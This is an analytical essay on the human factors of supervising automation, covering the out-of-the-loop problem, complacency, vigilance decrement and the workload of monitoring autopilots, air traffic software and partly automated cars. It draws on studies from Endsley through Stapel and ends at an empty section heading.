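A person who delegates a task to a machine often has to be ready to take it back. A commander whose swarm has lost its target has to notice, work out what went wrong, decide what to do and take over. People tend to be slower at this when they have been watching a machine than when they have been doing the task themselves. Human factors researchers call this slowness the out-of-the-loop problem.

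The U.S. Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist attributes the delay to a loss of situation awareness, the person's grasp of what is happening and what comes next. It gives three causes: displays that provide too little feedback, reliance on human monitoring, and a shift from active to passive processing of information. Only the reliance on monitoring involves attention in the everyday sense, so a supervisor who never looks away from the screen can still be affected by the other two.

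### From a quiet flight to a late takeover

Suppose a fault makes an airliner burn fuel from one wing faster than the other. The autopilot keeps the wings level by holding the controls slightly to one side, and a little further every few minutes. A pilot flying by hand would feel the growing pull, but a pilot watching the autopilot sees instruments that correctly show level wings. When the autopilot reaches the limit of its authority, it switches off and the aircraft immediately starts to roll, leaving the pilot a few seconds to discover a fault that has been developing for an hour.

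In her slides on the future of automation, Endsley notes that changes in feedback can be intentional or unintentional. A designer might deliberately remove a reading that the pilot no longer needs for routine flying, or might accidentally remove the pull on the controls, never having thought of it as information.

Lapses in monitoring cause a different kind of delay. A pilot who has checked the fuel gauges dozens of times and found nothing wrong may start checking them less often, or look at them without taking in the numbers. If an imbalance then develops, the pilot won't notice it until the next proper check, even if the gauges show it clearly. Even a pilot who understands the fault at a glance will have lost that time.

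Passive processing mostly slows the diagnosis of a failure. A pilot who watches the flight computer choose a detour around a storm knows the route but may not have thought about the wind, the fuel or the airports within reach, which the pilot would have had to compare to plan the detour without the computer. If the computer then fails, the pilot may notice immediately but has to start the reasoning from the beginning.

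The Air Force office adds that pilots misread automation even when they are paying attention to it, and that highly trained pilots don't fully understand all the modes of their navigation and guidance systems. Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg as a possible example, in which the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, that angle is a descent of about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times as fast as the crew intended. If so, the automation was working properly and there was no fault to trigger an alarm.

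It is easy to read too much into accidents as evidence for the out-of-the-loop problem. *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (Casner, Hutchins and Norman, 2016) originally described the 1988 crash of an A320 at an air show as a fight for control between the crew and the automation. John Lauber, a former member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown so low and so slowly that the aircraft couldn't climb over the trees. Norman published a correction and said, reasonably, that the argument didn't depend on the example, but three experts on automation had still repeated a rumour that supported their case. Experiments are better evidence because the researchers choose when the automation fails and can compare people who had different amounts of it.

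### A navigation aid that stops working

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make a series of decisions about car journeys with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. They compared five levels of automation: the person decided alone, the system gave advice, the system acted if the person agreed, the system acted unless the person objected, or the system decided everything itself. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

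People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Awareness fell most under full automation, and less when people kept more control over the decisions. They mainly lost understanding. They could still report the facts on the display, but they were worse at saying what those facts meant for the journey.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause, because people who had simply stopped looking should have missed the facts too. The inference is sensible but indirect, since low awareness and slow decisions occurred together and nobody manipulated awareness by itself. A set of car journeys is also very different from work in a cockpit, where the situation keeps changing while the person thinks.

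In Endsley's later experiment with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people recovered less well from a failure when the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. Their awareness was higher when it chose among the options. The 1995 experiment suggests that people need to keep making decisions, while the 1999 one suggests that they need to keep carrying out the actions themselves. Both results suggest that some involvement helps, but they conflict on which part of the job a designer should leave to the person.

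### When attending less is reasonable

Attention is limited, and someone who checks a very reliable machine every few seconds is neglecting something else. Paying less attention to the machine can therefore be reasonable, though people often call it lazy or careless. A small calculation shows how much checking makes sense.

Let each check cost an amount c, in time lost to other work. Faults arise at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and an unnoticed fault does damage worth L per hour until somebody finds it. A person who checks every T hours spends c/T per hour on checking. On average that person finds each fault T/2 hours after it starts, so the damage comes to λLT/2 per hour. The total cost is

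c/T + λLT/2

and it is lowest when T = √(2c/λL).

Because of the square root, if faults become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. An operator who was right to check every 10 seconds should now check every 100, so the average delay before noticing a fault rises from 5 seconds to 50. Total damage still falls by a factor of ten, since there are 100 times fewer faults and each lasts ten times as long. A more reliable machine can therefore be safer overall even though its supervisor, without being careless, reacts much more slowly when it fails.

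Endsley calls a closely related pattern the automation conundrum. As automation does more of the work and becomes more reliable, its supervisors become less likely to know the critical information and less able to take over. She attributes this to lost engagement and misplaced trust as well as to how people divide their attention, but the calculation shows that some of it would happen even to a perfectly rational supervisor.

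One problem with using this argument as an excuse is that it assumes damage builds up steadily. That might be true of a slow leak in a chemical plant, but a car drifting towards a barrier does no damage for two seconds and then a great deal. Checking every 100 seconds would be almost useless, so the driver has to watch nearly all the time or accept that watching won't prevent the crash.

The person who saves effort by not watching the machine may also not be the one harmed when it fails. A driver who reads a message benefits from doing so, while a cyclist may bear much of the harm. A choice that is rational for the driver can therefore be bad for everyone else on the road.

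The operator also doesn't know the failure rate, λ, and experience is weak evidence about rare events. After 300 trips without a fault, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one trip in 100, by the rule of thumb that the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. Yet 300 good trips, which a commuter easily makes in a year, are enough to make most people feel safe.

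### Complacency

Complacency means checking a machine less often than its fault rate and the stakes justify. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued for a standard like this in the early 2000s. He reasoned that a missed fault can't by itself prove complacency, because even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss some faults. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often the person should have looked and compare that with how often they did.

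The Air Force office uses the word to mean over-trust, at the opposite end of a scale from resistance to using the machine at all. It wants people to trust a system according to how well it does a particular task in a particular situation, since a good overall record may hide a weakness in heavy rain, for example. Over-trust often leads to too little checking, but a controller who knows that the software misses conflicts may still not check it because four aircraft are calling on the radio.

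The best-known experiments on complacency are by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, they kept a moving target centred by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored a set of gauges and corrected malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some people, the routine corrected a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

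People caught about 82% of the malfunctions the automation missed when its detection rate varied, but about 33% when the rate stayed constant. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes, so it seems that people first learned how the automation behaved, then stopped watching it closely if its behavior didn't change.

In the second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges. They detected the failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant. This counts against the idea that automation alone makes people inattentive. They had enough attention for the gauges, but directed it elsewhere when they also had two manual tasks to do.

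It is harder to say whether they were complacent in Moray's sense, because a laboratory game gives no way to weigh missed malfunctions against bad steering. Without that, there is no correct rate of checking to compare theirs with, although missing two malfunctions in three looks like far too little checking. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) got closer by recording which readings people looked up before they accepted an automated diagnosis. The researchers knew which readings each diagnosis required, and people usually looked up fewer. This is better evidence of complacency because it measures the checking directly.

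### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

Each of these experiments used one task. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) statistically combined the results of 18 studies in a meta-analysis. As the degree of automation rose, performance improved and workload fell while the automation worked, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. They named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

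The losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing or carrying out an action. In the cockpit, that is the step from a display that sorts storms by severity to a computer that recommends the detour. This step is an appealing place for a boundary because a pilot who receives only an analysis still has to decide what to do.

In the air traffic study by Griffiths and colleagues, the two groups of students were on either side of that boundary. The software highlighted conflicts for one group and resolved them automatically for the other. After training and half an hour of manual practice, the students worked through three half-hour scenarios, each with two conflicts that the software missed.

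Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts the automation missed. An aircraft at 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, and the minimum safe separation was 5 nautical miles. The difference between the groups was just under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect by the usual conventions.

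However, the groups didn't differ reliably in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. The 12.1 seconds therefore describes only late takeovers in the conflicts that students caught. Workload was slightly lower with more automation, but that difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.08).

The result fits the lumberjack effect, but the team didn't measure awareness, so it doesn't show that lost awareness was the cause. Practice could also explain the result, because the students with highlighting had to judge pairs of aircraft all the time, while those with the more capable software could leave most of that work to it. The students with highlighting also intervened more often between aircraft that would have passed safely, so they may have been faster partly because they were readier to act.

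The trust ratings also don't fit a simple complacency explanation. Students trusted the higher-degree automation much more. But across both groups, a student whose trust rose one point above their own average was 1.36 times more likely to resolve the next conflict that the software missed. Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve it after a one-point rise in workload, and 1.4 times less likely after a one-point rise in fatigue. If the main danger were that trusting, underworked people stop paying attention, these effects should have gone the other way.

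In an earlier experiment, the same team found that rising trust came before slower takeovers, but the 2025 study did not reproduce this. One possible reason is that the student trusted the software more after learning which cases it could handle. It seems unwise to infer from a trust rating alone that someone has stopped paying attention.

Both groups also had unusually good reason to stay alert, because their software failed on one conflict in five, or about once every 15 minutes. An operator whose automation fails once a year would sensibly check far less, so the delay could be much longer outside the laboratory. But it could also be shorter, because professionals know their systems better than students with 25 minutes of training.

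### Do professionals show the same pattern?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the lumberjack effect carries over to skilled work. Most studies in the meta-analysis used novices on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning work with full simulations of plant control rooms, including those at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, where professional operators run a simulated nuclear plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a talk subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment", lists simulator studies of automation going back to 1997.

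Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* that more automation did not bring the predicted mix of better routine performance and worse awareness and recovery. In their response to Kaber, they also questioned the predictive value of models based on levels of automation.

A control room might differ from a student experiment in several ways. Operators work in crews, so one person may notice what another has missed. They have spent years learning how the plant behaves, and can often tell from one odd reading that something upstream has gone wrong. Automation in a plant also usually controls one part of a large process, and the operator stays busy with the rest.

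Wickens and Onnasch, who had worked on the meta-analysis, replied with two colleagues in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They accepted that the study hadn't found an effect of the degree of automation (DOA), but denied that it had tested their claim properly. They objected to how it assessed situation awareness, and they suspected that it had too little statistical power, meaning too small a chance of detecting a real effect.

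The objection about statistical power is serious for research on professionals. Griffiths and colleagues found a difference of 0.46 standard deviations between their groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size between two separate groups, researchers need about 75 people in each. They need fewer if everyone works under both conditions, but licensed nuclear operators are scarce and expensive, and a study with a handful of crews can easily miss a moderate effect.

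The reply also has a weakness, because if every realistic study is too small to count, only the evidence from students will ever be left. Wickens and colleagues didn't go that far. They wanted Jamieson and Skraaning's strong conclusion tempered and more research done in complex settings, which seems right. The lumberjack effect is well supported for newcomers on laboratory tasks, but nobody yet knows how large it is among experienced crews. A null result from a control room is a good reason not to tell plant designers to expect a particular loss of awareness, but it doesn't justify assuming there will be none.

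### Drivers in partly automated cars

Drivers are more like the students than the nuclear operators, because most have had no training in supervising automation. A typical partly automated car stays in its lane and maintains its speed and its distance from the car in front. The driver remains responsible and must take over if the system makes a mistake, often without any warning.

Casner, Hutchins and Norman argued that drivers feel falsely secure when a car does most of the driving. Norman has long held that automation is most dangerous when the machine does most of the job but not all of it, a warning he traces to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983. Drivers whose cars control only speed keep watching the road because they have to steer, while a fully automated car doesn't need a driver. Between these levels of automation, drivers have little to do until safety depends on them taking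 over.

It is very hard to stay ready for that moment because serious crashes are so rare. In 2014, there was about one death for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. One driver covering 13,000 miles a year would need about 7,700 years to drive that far. But Americans drove almost three trillion miles that year, and more than 33,000 people died. A driver can be right that nothing will happen on today's trip, but many people can still die if drivers across the country pay less attention for that reason.

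Norman says a driver needs at least 10 seconds to notice something is wrong and work out what it is. At 60 miles an hour, the car travels about 270 metres in that time. Airline pilots can take minutes to do this, but at cruising altitude they usually have that long. He therefore thinks it is misguided for traffic law to rely on drivers being ready to take over.

Ten seconds is much longer than the average in takeover experiments. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, or some 73 metres at the same speed. But in most such experiments the car signals the driver to take over, usually with a sound or a light, so the driver doesn't have to notice the problem unaided, which is often the slowest part. When a partly automated car follows the wrong lane marking without warning, Norman's longer figure may be more accurate,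 though the time will vary a lot with the driver and the fault.

Evidence from real roads supports the concern about attention. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with the Autopilot system for a month. None had used such a system before. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. Most warnings ended quickly, typically after the driver nudged the wheel, and fewer escalated as the weeks went by.

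Over the same period, however, the drivers spent more time on other activities, looked away from the road more and took both hands off the wheel more often around the warnings. They also went back to other things sooner after each warning stopped. They seem to have learned the timing of the warnings and begun to treat them as the signal to look up, rather than learned to pay more attention. This resembles the constant-reliability group of 1993, since people can learn from a predictable system how little attention they can get away with. The study included only fourteen beginners in one model of car, so it can't show how common the pattern is among owners. It also didn't measure whether anyone would have been slower in an emergency.

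Steering design may also matter. Some systems let the driver steer along with the automation, while others switch off when the driver turns the wheel. IIHS researchers call the first kind cooperative steering. The Cars.com article *Partial Driving Automation May Be Teaching Drivers Wrong Behaviors* describes an IIHS study by Alexandra Mueller and colleagues that linked cooperative steering to drivers' willingness to take action. According to Mueller, this design may affect drivers implicitly, regardless of how they think their system works. This fits the idea that people stay more involved when they keep some of the physical work, though drivers who are willing to steer must still notice when they need to.

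## Why can watching a machine be more demanding than doing the task?

A partly automated car takes over tasks such as steering and braking, but the driver has to watch for rare faults. Physical and routine demands can therefore fall while the demand for sustained attention rises. Whether the job gets easier or harder overall depends on which change is larger.

A task can be demanding even if it involves few actions, because workload also depends on how much thought the task takes. Steering along an empty motorway takes hundreds of small movements, which an experienced driver makes with hardly any thought. Watching for a fault takes no movement, but it is difficult to turn into a habit when the fault could take many forms.

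For example, a technician in a hospital pharmacy used to sort patients' pills into boxes by hand. A machine now fills 1,000 boxes a shift, 10 of them wrongly, and the technician checks each box as it goes past. If the technician catches 90% of the faulty boxes, one patient receives the wrong pills. If the technician catches only 70%, three patients do, even though the technician still looked at all 1,000 boxes.

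The new arrangement could still be safer than the old one, despite being more tiring, if the technician used to fill 20 in every 1,000 boxes wrongly by hand.

### How quickly attention slips

Research on this problem began in the Second World War. British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay searched their radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more and more blips as a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 National Academies chapter.

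The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his laboratory version, the Clock Test, a pointer moved round a blank dial in small steps, and the observer had to report occasional double steps. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement.

In later experiments the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. When the watching was especially demanding, the decline could begin within the first few minutes. A supervisor who takes a break every half hour may therefore go through most of the decline before the first break.

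Missing more faults doesn't have to mean seeing them less well. The technician might still notice that a box looks odd but have become less willing to stop the line for it. Researchers distinguish these possibilities with signal detection theory, which takes account of false alarms as well as correct detections. If H is the share of faulty boxes that the technician stops and F is the share of good boxes that the technician stops by mistake, then sensitivity is

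d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose that the technician at first stops 9 of the 10 faulty boxes and 20 of the 990 good ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.33. Later the technician stops only 7 faulty boxes. If the number of good boxes stopped has also fallen, to two or three, d′ is unchanged and the technician simply wants stronger evidence before acting. If the technician still stops 20 good boxes, d′ has dropped to about 2.57, and the technician really has become worse at telling good boxes from bad.

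Many studies have found the first pattern. The National Academies chapter suggests that people become more cautious as they learn how rare the signals are, which would be a sensible adjustment rather than a sign of exhaustion. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding conditions, such as when signals are hard to make out, events come quickly, or observers have to compare what they see with something they remember. A falling detection rate is therefore weak evidence by itself that watching is hard work, although patients still get the wrong pills whichever explanation is right.

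### Evidence that watching is hard work

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed the research on watching in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* and concluded that it is mentally demanding and stressful. They based this partly on people's reports of their own workload and stress. Psychologists had previously thought of watching as tedious but easy.

Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, collected such reports from 64 students who played inspectors in an electronics factory. Pictures of parts appeared for a fifth of a second each, 20 a minute, for 50 minutes. Each part was a large dot with a smaller dot on each side, and it was damaged if one small dot was 1.5 centimetres from the large one instead of 1 centimetre. Of the 1,000 parts, 50 were damaged.

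In one experiment, half of the students pressed a key whenever they saw a damaged part, while the others pressed it for every good part and held back for a damaged one. Ian Robertson and colleagues had devised the second version to make people respond mindlessly by getting them into a rhythm of pressing. If people miss signals because they stop making an effort, the second group should have reported less workload and stress than the first.

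The two groups of inspectors had almost identical average scores on the NASA-TLX, the workload questionnaire. Both averages were towards the upper end of the scale and far above the scores of other students, who had sorted playing cards by suit. Both groups were also more distressed and less engaged than the card sorters. The inspectors' worries about their own performance rose from 0.20 standard deviations below the questionnaire's norm to 0.56 above it, which suggests they had not stopped thinking about the task.

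As intended, the card sorting clearly showed that the questionnaires could register an easy job. But the card sorters worked for four minutes and the inspectors for 50, so some of the difference may come from the length of the session. Nobody in the experiment assembled parts, so the scores show that inspection is demanding, but not that it is more demanding than assembly.

In a 2004 experiment by James Szalma and colleagues, people spent 40 minutes watching or listening for changes in how long a signal lasted. They detected the changes better by ear than by eye. Their workload scores were in the middle of the scale, but their frustration rose steadily over the session. This experiment, too, measured only watching. Its middling scores are a reason not to assume that every watch is as punishing as the one in the imaginary factory.

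Two experiments by Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton are closer to supervising a real machine. In one, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards on the road. By the end of the drive they detected 30% fewer hazards than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also reacted more slowly, and they rated the job demanding and stressful.

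The team then varied how hard the watching was, in an experiment that Rice University publicised in *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). Sixty licensed drivers travelled along a straight, foggy road past cars that had stopped at junctions. They had to press a button if a car stuck out 38 centimetres into their lane, and each car was visible for only a third of a second. The drivers got worse at detecting these cars after the first 10 minutes. They rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration all above the midpoint of the scale.

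The drive was very unusual. Half of the drivers passed a car every two seconds at 60 miles an hour, which means a junction every 54 metres, and about one car in 19 was dangerous. Supervising a car on a real motorway requires far fewer judgements and usually allows more time for each, so the results apply better to the pharmacy technician than to most commuters. Neither experiment had a group that drove by hand, a comparison the researchers called for.

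### Why detection declines

Warm and his co-authors favour resource theory, the view that watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the brain can restore it. Harder watching should therefore produce more misses and a steeper decline in performance.

Much of the evidence fits the idea that watching is demanding. People detect fewer signals when events come faster, even if the proportion of events that are signals stays the same. They also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, which prevents them from resting in between. In Greenlee's second experiment, drivers caught more hazards when the stopped cars came half as often, and when the cars alternated predictably between the left and right sides of the road.

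*Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) adds physiological evidence from an experiment that used ultrasound to measure how fast blood flowed through the arteries supplying the brain. Over a 30-minute watch, blood flow slowed as observers detected fewer signals. It stayed level in people who looked at the same display without having to detect anything, so the slowing didn't come simply from sitting in front of a dull screen. Blood also flowed faster when observers had to compare lines with a remembered length than when they could compare two lines on the screen, although the researchers had made the tasks equally hard for a fresh observer.

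This is consistent with a shrinking supply of attention but doesn't establish one, since someone who gradually lost interest and tried less hard would presumably need less blood flow too.

Greenlee's second experiment also raises two problems for the theory. Detection fell by 20% in the hardest version of the task and 6% in the easiest, as the theory predicts, but the difference could have been due to chance. And drivers rated all versions as about equally demanding. If their ratings didn't vary with the difficulty of the task, high ratings are weak evidence that the task had drained them.

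Another explanation is underload, the idea that people with too little to do become bored or drowsy and withdraw their attention. If so, adding demands should help. In experiments by Jack Adams and colleagues, people watched between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours, and their performance declined little or not at all, though they missed plenty of signals throughout. That result is hard to explain with resource theory. But in Greenlee's second experiment, adding demands made detection worse, contrary to what underload predicts.

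Robertson's mindlessness account is a variant of underload in which the person may be wide awake but is responding out of routine. He and his colleagues found that absent-minded people did worse on their version of the watching task. But Grier and colleagues cite an experiment in which absent-minded people did as well as others on an ordinary watch and rated it as more mentally demanding, so they seem to have compensated by trying harder. The high workload among Grier's own students is also hard to reconcile with mindlessness. However, students in the version designed to produce mindlessness wrongly rejected 15.8% of the good parts, compared with 3.0% in the other group. That version may therefore have been hard because students had to keep stopping a habitual movement.

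A third account is that the observer has plenty of attention but directs more and more of it to unrelated thoughts, such as dinner plans or an argument from the day before. If so, these thoughts should become more common as detection falls, and misses should cluster around them. High workload is compatible with this account, because repeatedly bringing one's attention back to a dull screen takes effort. The stress questionnaire in Grier's experiment is some evidence against it. After the watch, worries about the task had risen, but a broader worry score that included daydreaming and irrelevant thoughts was no higher than the norm. However, a questionnaire given at the end of 50 minutes is a crude measure of daydreams that may last only ten seconds.

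Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, argued in 2013 that experimenters largely create the decrement by making people watch artificial displays that the participants didn't choose and can't rearrange or leave. On this view, the decline should shrink or disappear when the task is realistic and the person has some control over it. Szalma and colleagues supported part of this in 2014, when people who moved through a realistic three-dimensional scene showed no decline. But detection did decline among Greenlee's drivers, who also moved through a three-dimensional scene.

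Realism alone therefore doesn't prevent the decrement. Mackworth's problem began with airmen hunting real submarines, so it can't be only a product of the laboratory. But Hancock could reply that someone else had imposed the radar screen on the airmen and designed it badly. His point about imposition is hard to test in a normal experiment, because the experimenter assigns the task. A fairer test might compare people assigned to watch for birds with keen birdwatchers who chose to.

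Which explanation is right matters in practice, because a bored supervisor needs more to do and an exhausted one needs less. Some findings fit all of the explanations. Warm and colleagues note that reliable warnings before each signal eliminate the decline, but a warning would let a tired observer rest, wake a drowsy one and bring back a daydreamer's attention. More than one explanation is probably right. Depletion plausibly explains the decline in fast, fine inspection, while underload better fits a quiet night on the motorway.

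### Drivers usually say that automation is easier

Drivers rate automated driving as less work than manual driving, which suggests that watching is not generally more demanding than doing. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) combined 32 studies that used workload questionnaires and converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. Average workload was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, and 22.7 when the car steered as well. In all 15 studies that compared manual driving with cars that steered themselves, drivers reported less workload in the self-steering cars.

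A different kind of measurement gave a similar result. Across 12 studies, drivers did as many tasks as they could on a screen in the car. Those in the most automated cars completed about 2.6 times as many as manual drivers, so they evidently had plenty of time to look away from the road.

The burden of supervising also did not always grow with time. The review describes a simulator experiment by Saxby and colleagues in which automated and manual driving received the same workload ratings after 10 minutes. After 50 minutes, the ratings for manual driving had climbed considerably, while those for automated driving had stayed roughly the same.

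These are serious results, but they mostly concern a job other than supervising the automation. In the review, the most automated cars were generally meant to let the driver stop watching the road and to give a warning before handing back control. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, counted only six automated conditions in the review that required the driver to monitor. In those, workload was still 13.5 points lower than in manual driving, compared with about 21 points lower across all the automated conditions.

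The drives were also short. Sessions averaged an hour, including training, and most took place in simulators, where a lapse can't hurt anyone. De Winter and colleagues suggest that a long drive could increase workload if the driver had to stay attentive throughout.

Drivers may also report that supervising is easy because they aren't doing the hard part. In one simulator study in the review, drivers rated the workload of automated driving at 11 and manual driving at 24. When another car cut in just 10 centimetres ahead of them, half of the 20 drivers didn't brake. In a test-track study, eight of 30 drivers fell asleep even though researchers had warned them that the automatic steering could fail. Afterwards, 23 of the 30 said they wouldn't want an automated car if they had to supervise it. A low workload score from someone who slept through the drive is therefore weak evidence of how demanding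 it is to stay awake and watch.

### A direct comparison on the road

Stapel and his co-authors tried to measure how demanding it is to supervise automation in real driving. Sixteen people drove a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways, both manually and with the automation on. Some owned a Tesla and were used to the automation, while the others had never used it. The researchers repeatedly told all of them to stay attentive. Each person drove on a quiet stretch and on a busier one with more complicated junctions.

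The drivers rated their workload on the six NASA-TLX scales. The table shows their average scores alongside those from the 2014 review and from an earlier road test by Victoria Banks and Neville Stanton that Stapel and his co-authors describe.

| Drivers | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| De Winter and colleagues, average across studies | 43.5 | 22.7 |
| Stapel and colleagues, Tesla owners, busy road | 48.3 | 24.3 |
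| Stapel and colleagues, Tesla owners, quiet road | 32.0 | 10.2 |
| Stapel and colleagues, newcomers, busy road | 42.6 | 42.9 |
| Stapel and colleagues, newcomers, quiet road | 29.6 | 24.7 |
| Banks and Stanton, newcomers to a prototype | 27 | 42 |

The Tesla owners found supervising much easier than driving, but there was no reliable difference for newcomers. Only Banks and Stanton's drivers rated the automated drive as harder, and they had to answer interview questions while supervising a prototype that didn't always work well.

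However, Stapel and his co-authors also measured spare mental capacity by timing how quickly drivers pressed a button in response to tones. The drivers responded 38 milliseconds more slowly when supervising than when driving. The difference was 64 milliseconds on the busy road and 13 on the quiet one, though the contrast between the roads could have been chance. For comparison, driving manually typically slows people by about 52 milliseconds on this test compared with not driving. Supervising on the busy road therefore took up noticeably more capacity than driving, even for owners who had rated it as half the work.

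The researchers conclude that drivers underestimate how demanding attentive monitoring is. The drivers didn't report being sleepier with the automation on, which counts against drowsiness as an explanation for their slow responses. The drives in each condition lasted only about 10 minutes, so the extra load appeared before most of a vigilance decrement could have developed. Still, only 14 drivers provided usable response times, and a second task can affect how people do the first, so it would be rash to assume that the tones measured the true workload and the drivers' own reports were wrong.

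Overall scores can also hide frustration, as they did for the pilot with the faulty autopilot. In a simulator study of unreliable automation, de Winter and Stanton found that drivers reported less physical demand and effort than in manual driving but were more frustrated when the automation controlled their speed.

### When watching costs more than doing

Watching a machine is most likely to be more demanding than doing the task when the task takes skill but little thought. An experienced driver keeps to the lane almost automatically, so automated steering saves a lot of movement but not much attention, and the driver now has to monitor the machine as well as the traffic. By contrast, a warehouse worker who used to carry crates and now watches a robot carry them would probably find the new job easier, even if it is tedious, because the heavy physical work is gone.

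The machine's speed also matters. Suppose the pharmacy technician used to fill 60 boxes an hour and now checks 500. Each box takes less effort, but the technician handles more than eight times as many, and how often events arrive is one of the strongest influences on how well people keep watch. An hour of checking may therefore be more demanding than an hour of filling, although a manager who measures effort per box will think the job has become easier.

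Watching is also more likely to be the more demanding job when the person can't safely look away, the faults are subtle, and the person has to watch for more than 20 or 30 minutes without a break. It should be less demanding when the machine gives reliable warnings or when a late response does no harm. The Tesla owners' reports suggest that familiarity with the machine helps too, but their response times are a reason for caution.

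Most of these conditions come from experiments that tested only watching. Mackworth, Grier, Szalma and Greenlee showed that people find it hard to keep watch, or get worse at it, but none of their experiments had people do the same job by hand for the same length of time. The studies that compared the two mostly involved driving, used short sessions, and often let people neglect the watching. A better test would have the same technicians work full shifts, filling boxes on some days and checking the machine on others, while researchers measured their spare capacity and asked how hard they had worked.

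## Why do the shortfalls of automation raise workload and frustration?

Supervising a machine takes effort even when it works properly, and when it goes wrong, someone also has to fix the problem. An automation shortfall is any gap between what the operator needs or expects from automation and what it does, such as an error, a false alarm or a case the machine can't handle. Automation that works well usually lowers workload, as Onnasch and colleagues found, but shortfalls can cancel some or all of that reduction.

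This idea is much older than the Defense Science Board's 2016 study. In 1975, Bibby and colleagues wrote that a high degree of automation tends to reduce supervision to "99% boredom and 1% sudden terror", a line that de Winter, Stanton and colleagues quote in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (2016). Lisanne Bainbridge made most of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), and the aviation researcher Earl Wiener added to it later that decade. It is less clear who first claimed that shortfalls also cause frustration.

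### The cost of checking and repairing

Suppose a clerk in an accounts office takes 60 seconds to enter an invoice by hand. The firm then buys software that enters the invoices, and the clerk takes 15 seconds to check each entry. When an entry is wrong, the clerk needs another 180 seconds to repair it. If a share p of the entries are wrong, the average time per invoice in seconds is

15 + 180p

and this is below 60 only if p is below 45/180, or 25%.

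A repair might take three times as long as the original job because the clerk needs 60 seconds to find out what is wrong, 60 to cancel a payment that the software has already scheduled, and 60 to enter the invoice by hand. If the clerk could throw away a bad entry and start again, a repair would take only 60 seconds, and the software would save time at any failure rate below 75%. Cutting the repair time to a third saves as much time as cutting the number of errors to a third.

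Checking takes time on every invoice, including the correct ones. If the clerk finds a few expensive mistakes and starts spending 40 seconds on each check, the software saves time only at failure rates below 11% (20/180). Advice from a machine needs checking too. The U.S. Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist notes that a decision aid can slow decisions, because people have to consider its recommendation along with what they already know.

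The formula also works only if the clerk notices every mistake. A missed mistake takes none of the clerk's time, so a careless clerk would look efficient even while the firm paid the wrong suppliers.

### Average load and peak load

If 10% of the entries are wrong, the average time per invoice falls from 60 seconds to 33. But an invoice with a wrong entry takes the clerk 195 seconds, more than three times as long as it would have taken by hand.

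Suppose an invoice arrives every 75 seconds. A clerk working by hand is busy 80% of the time, and a clerk with the software 44%. Two or three more invoices arrive while the clerk fixes a wrong entry, but the clerk soon catches up if the next few entries are correct.

Catching up is much harder when many failures happen at the same time. A large supplier might change the layout of its invoices, so that half of all entries are wrong for one afternoon. Each invoice then takes 105 seconds on average, and the clerk falls another 24 minutes behind every hour. The average for the year hardly changes, but if the firm had cut its accounts staff because of the 33-second average, there would be nobody to help.

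### Help at the wrong time

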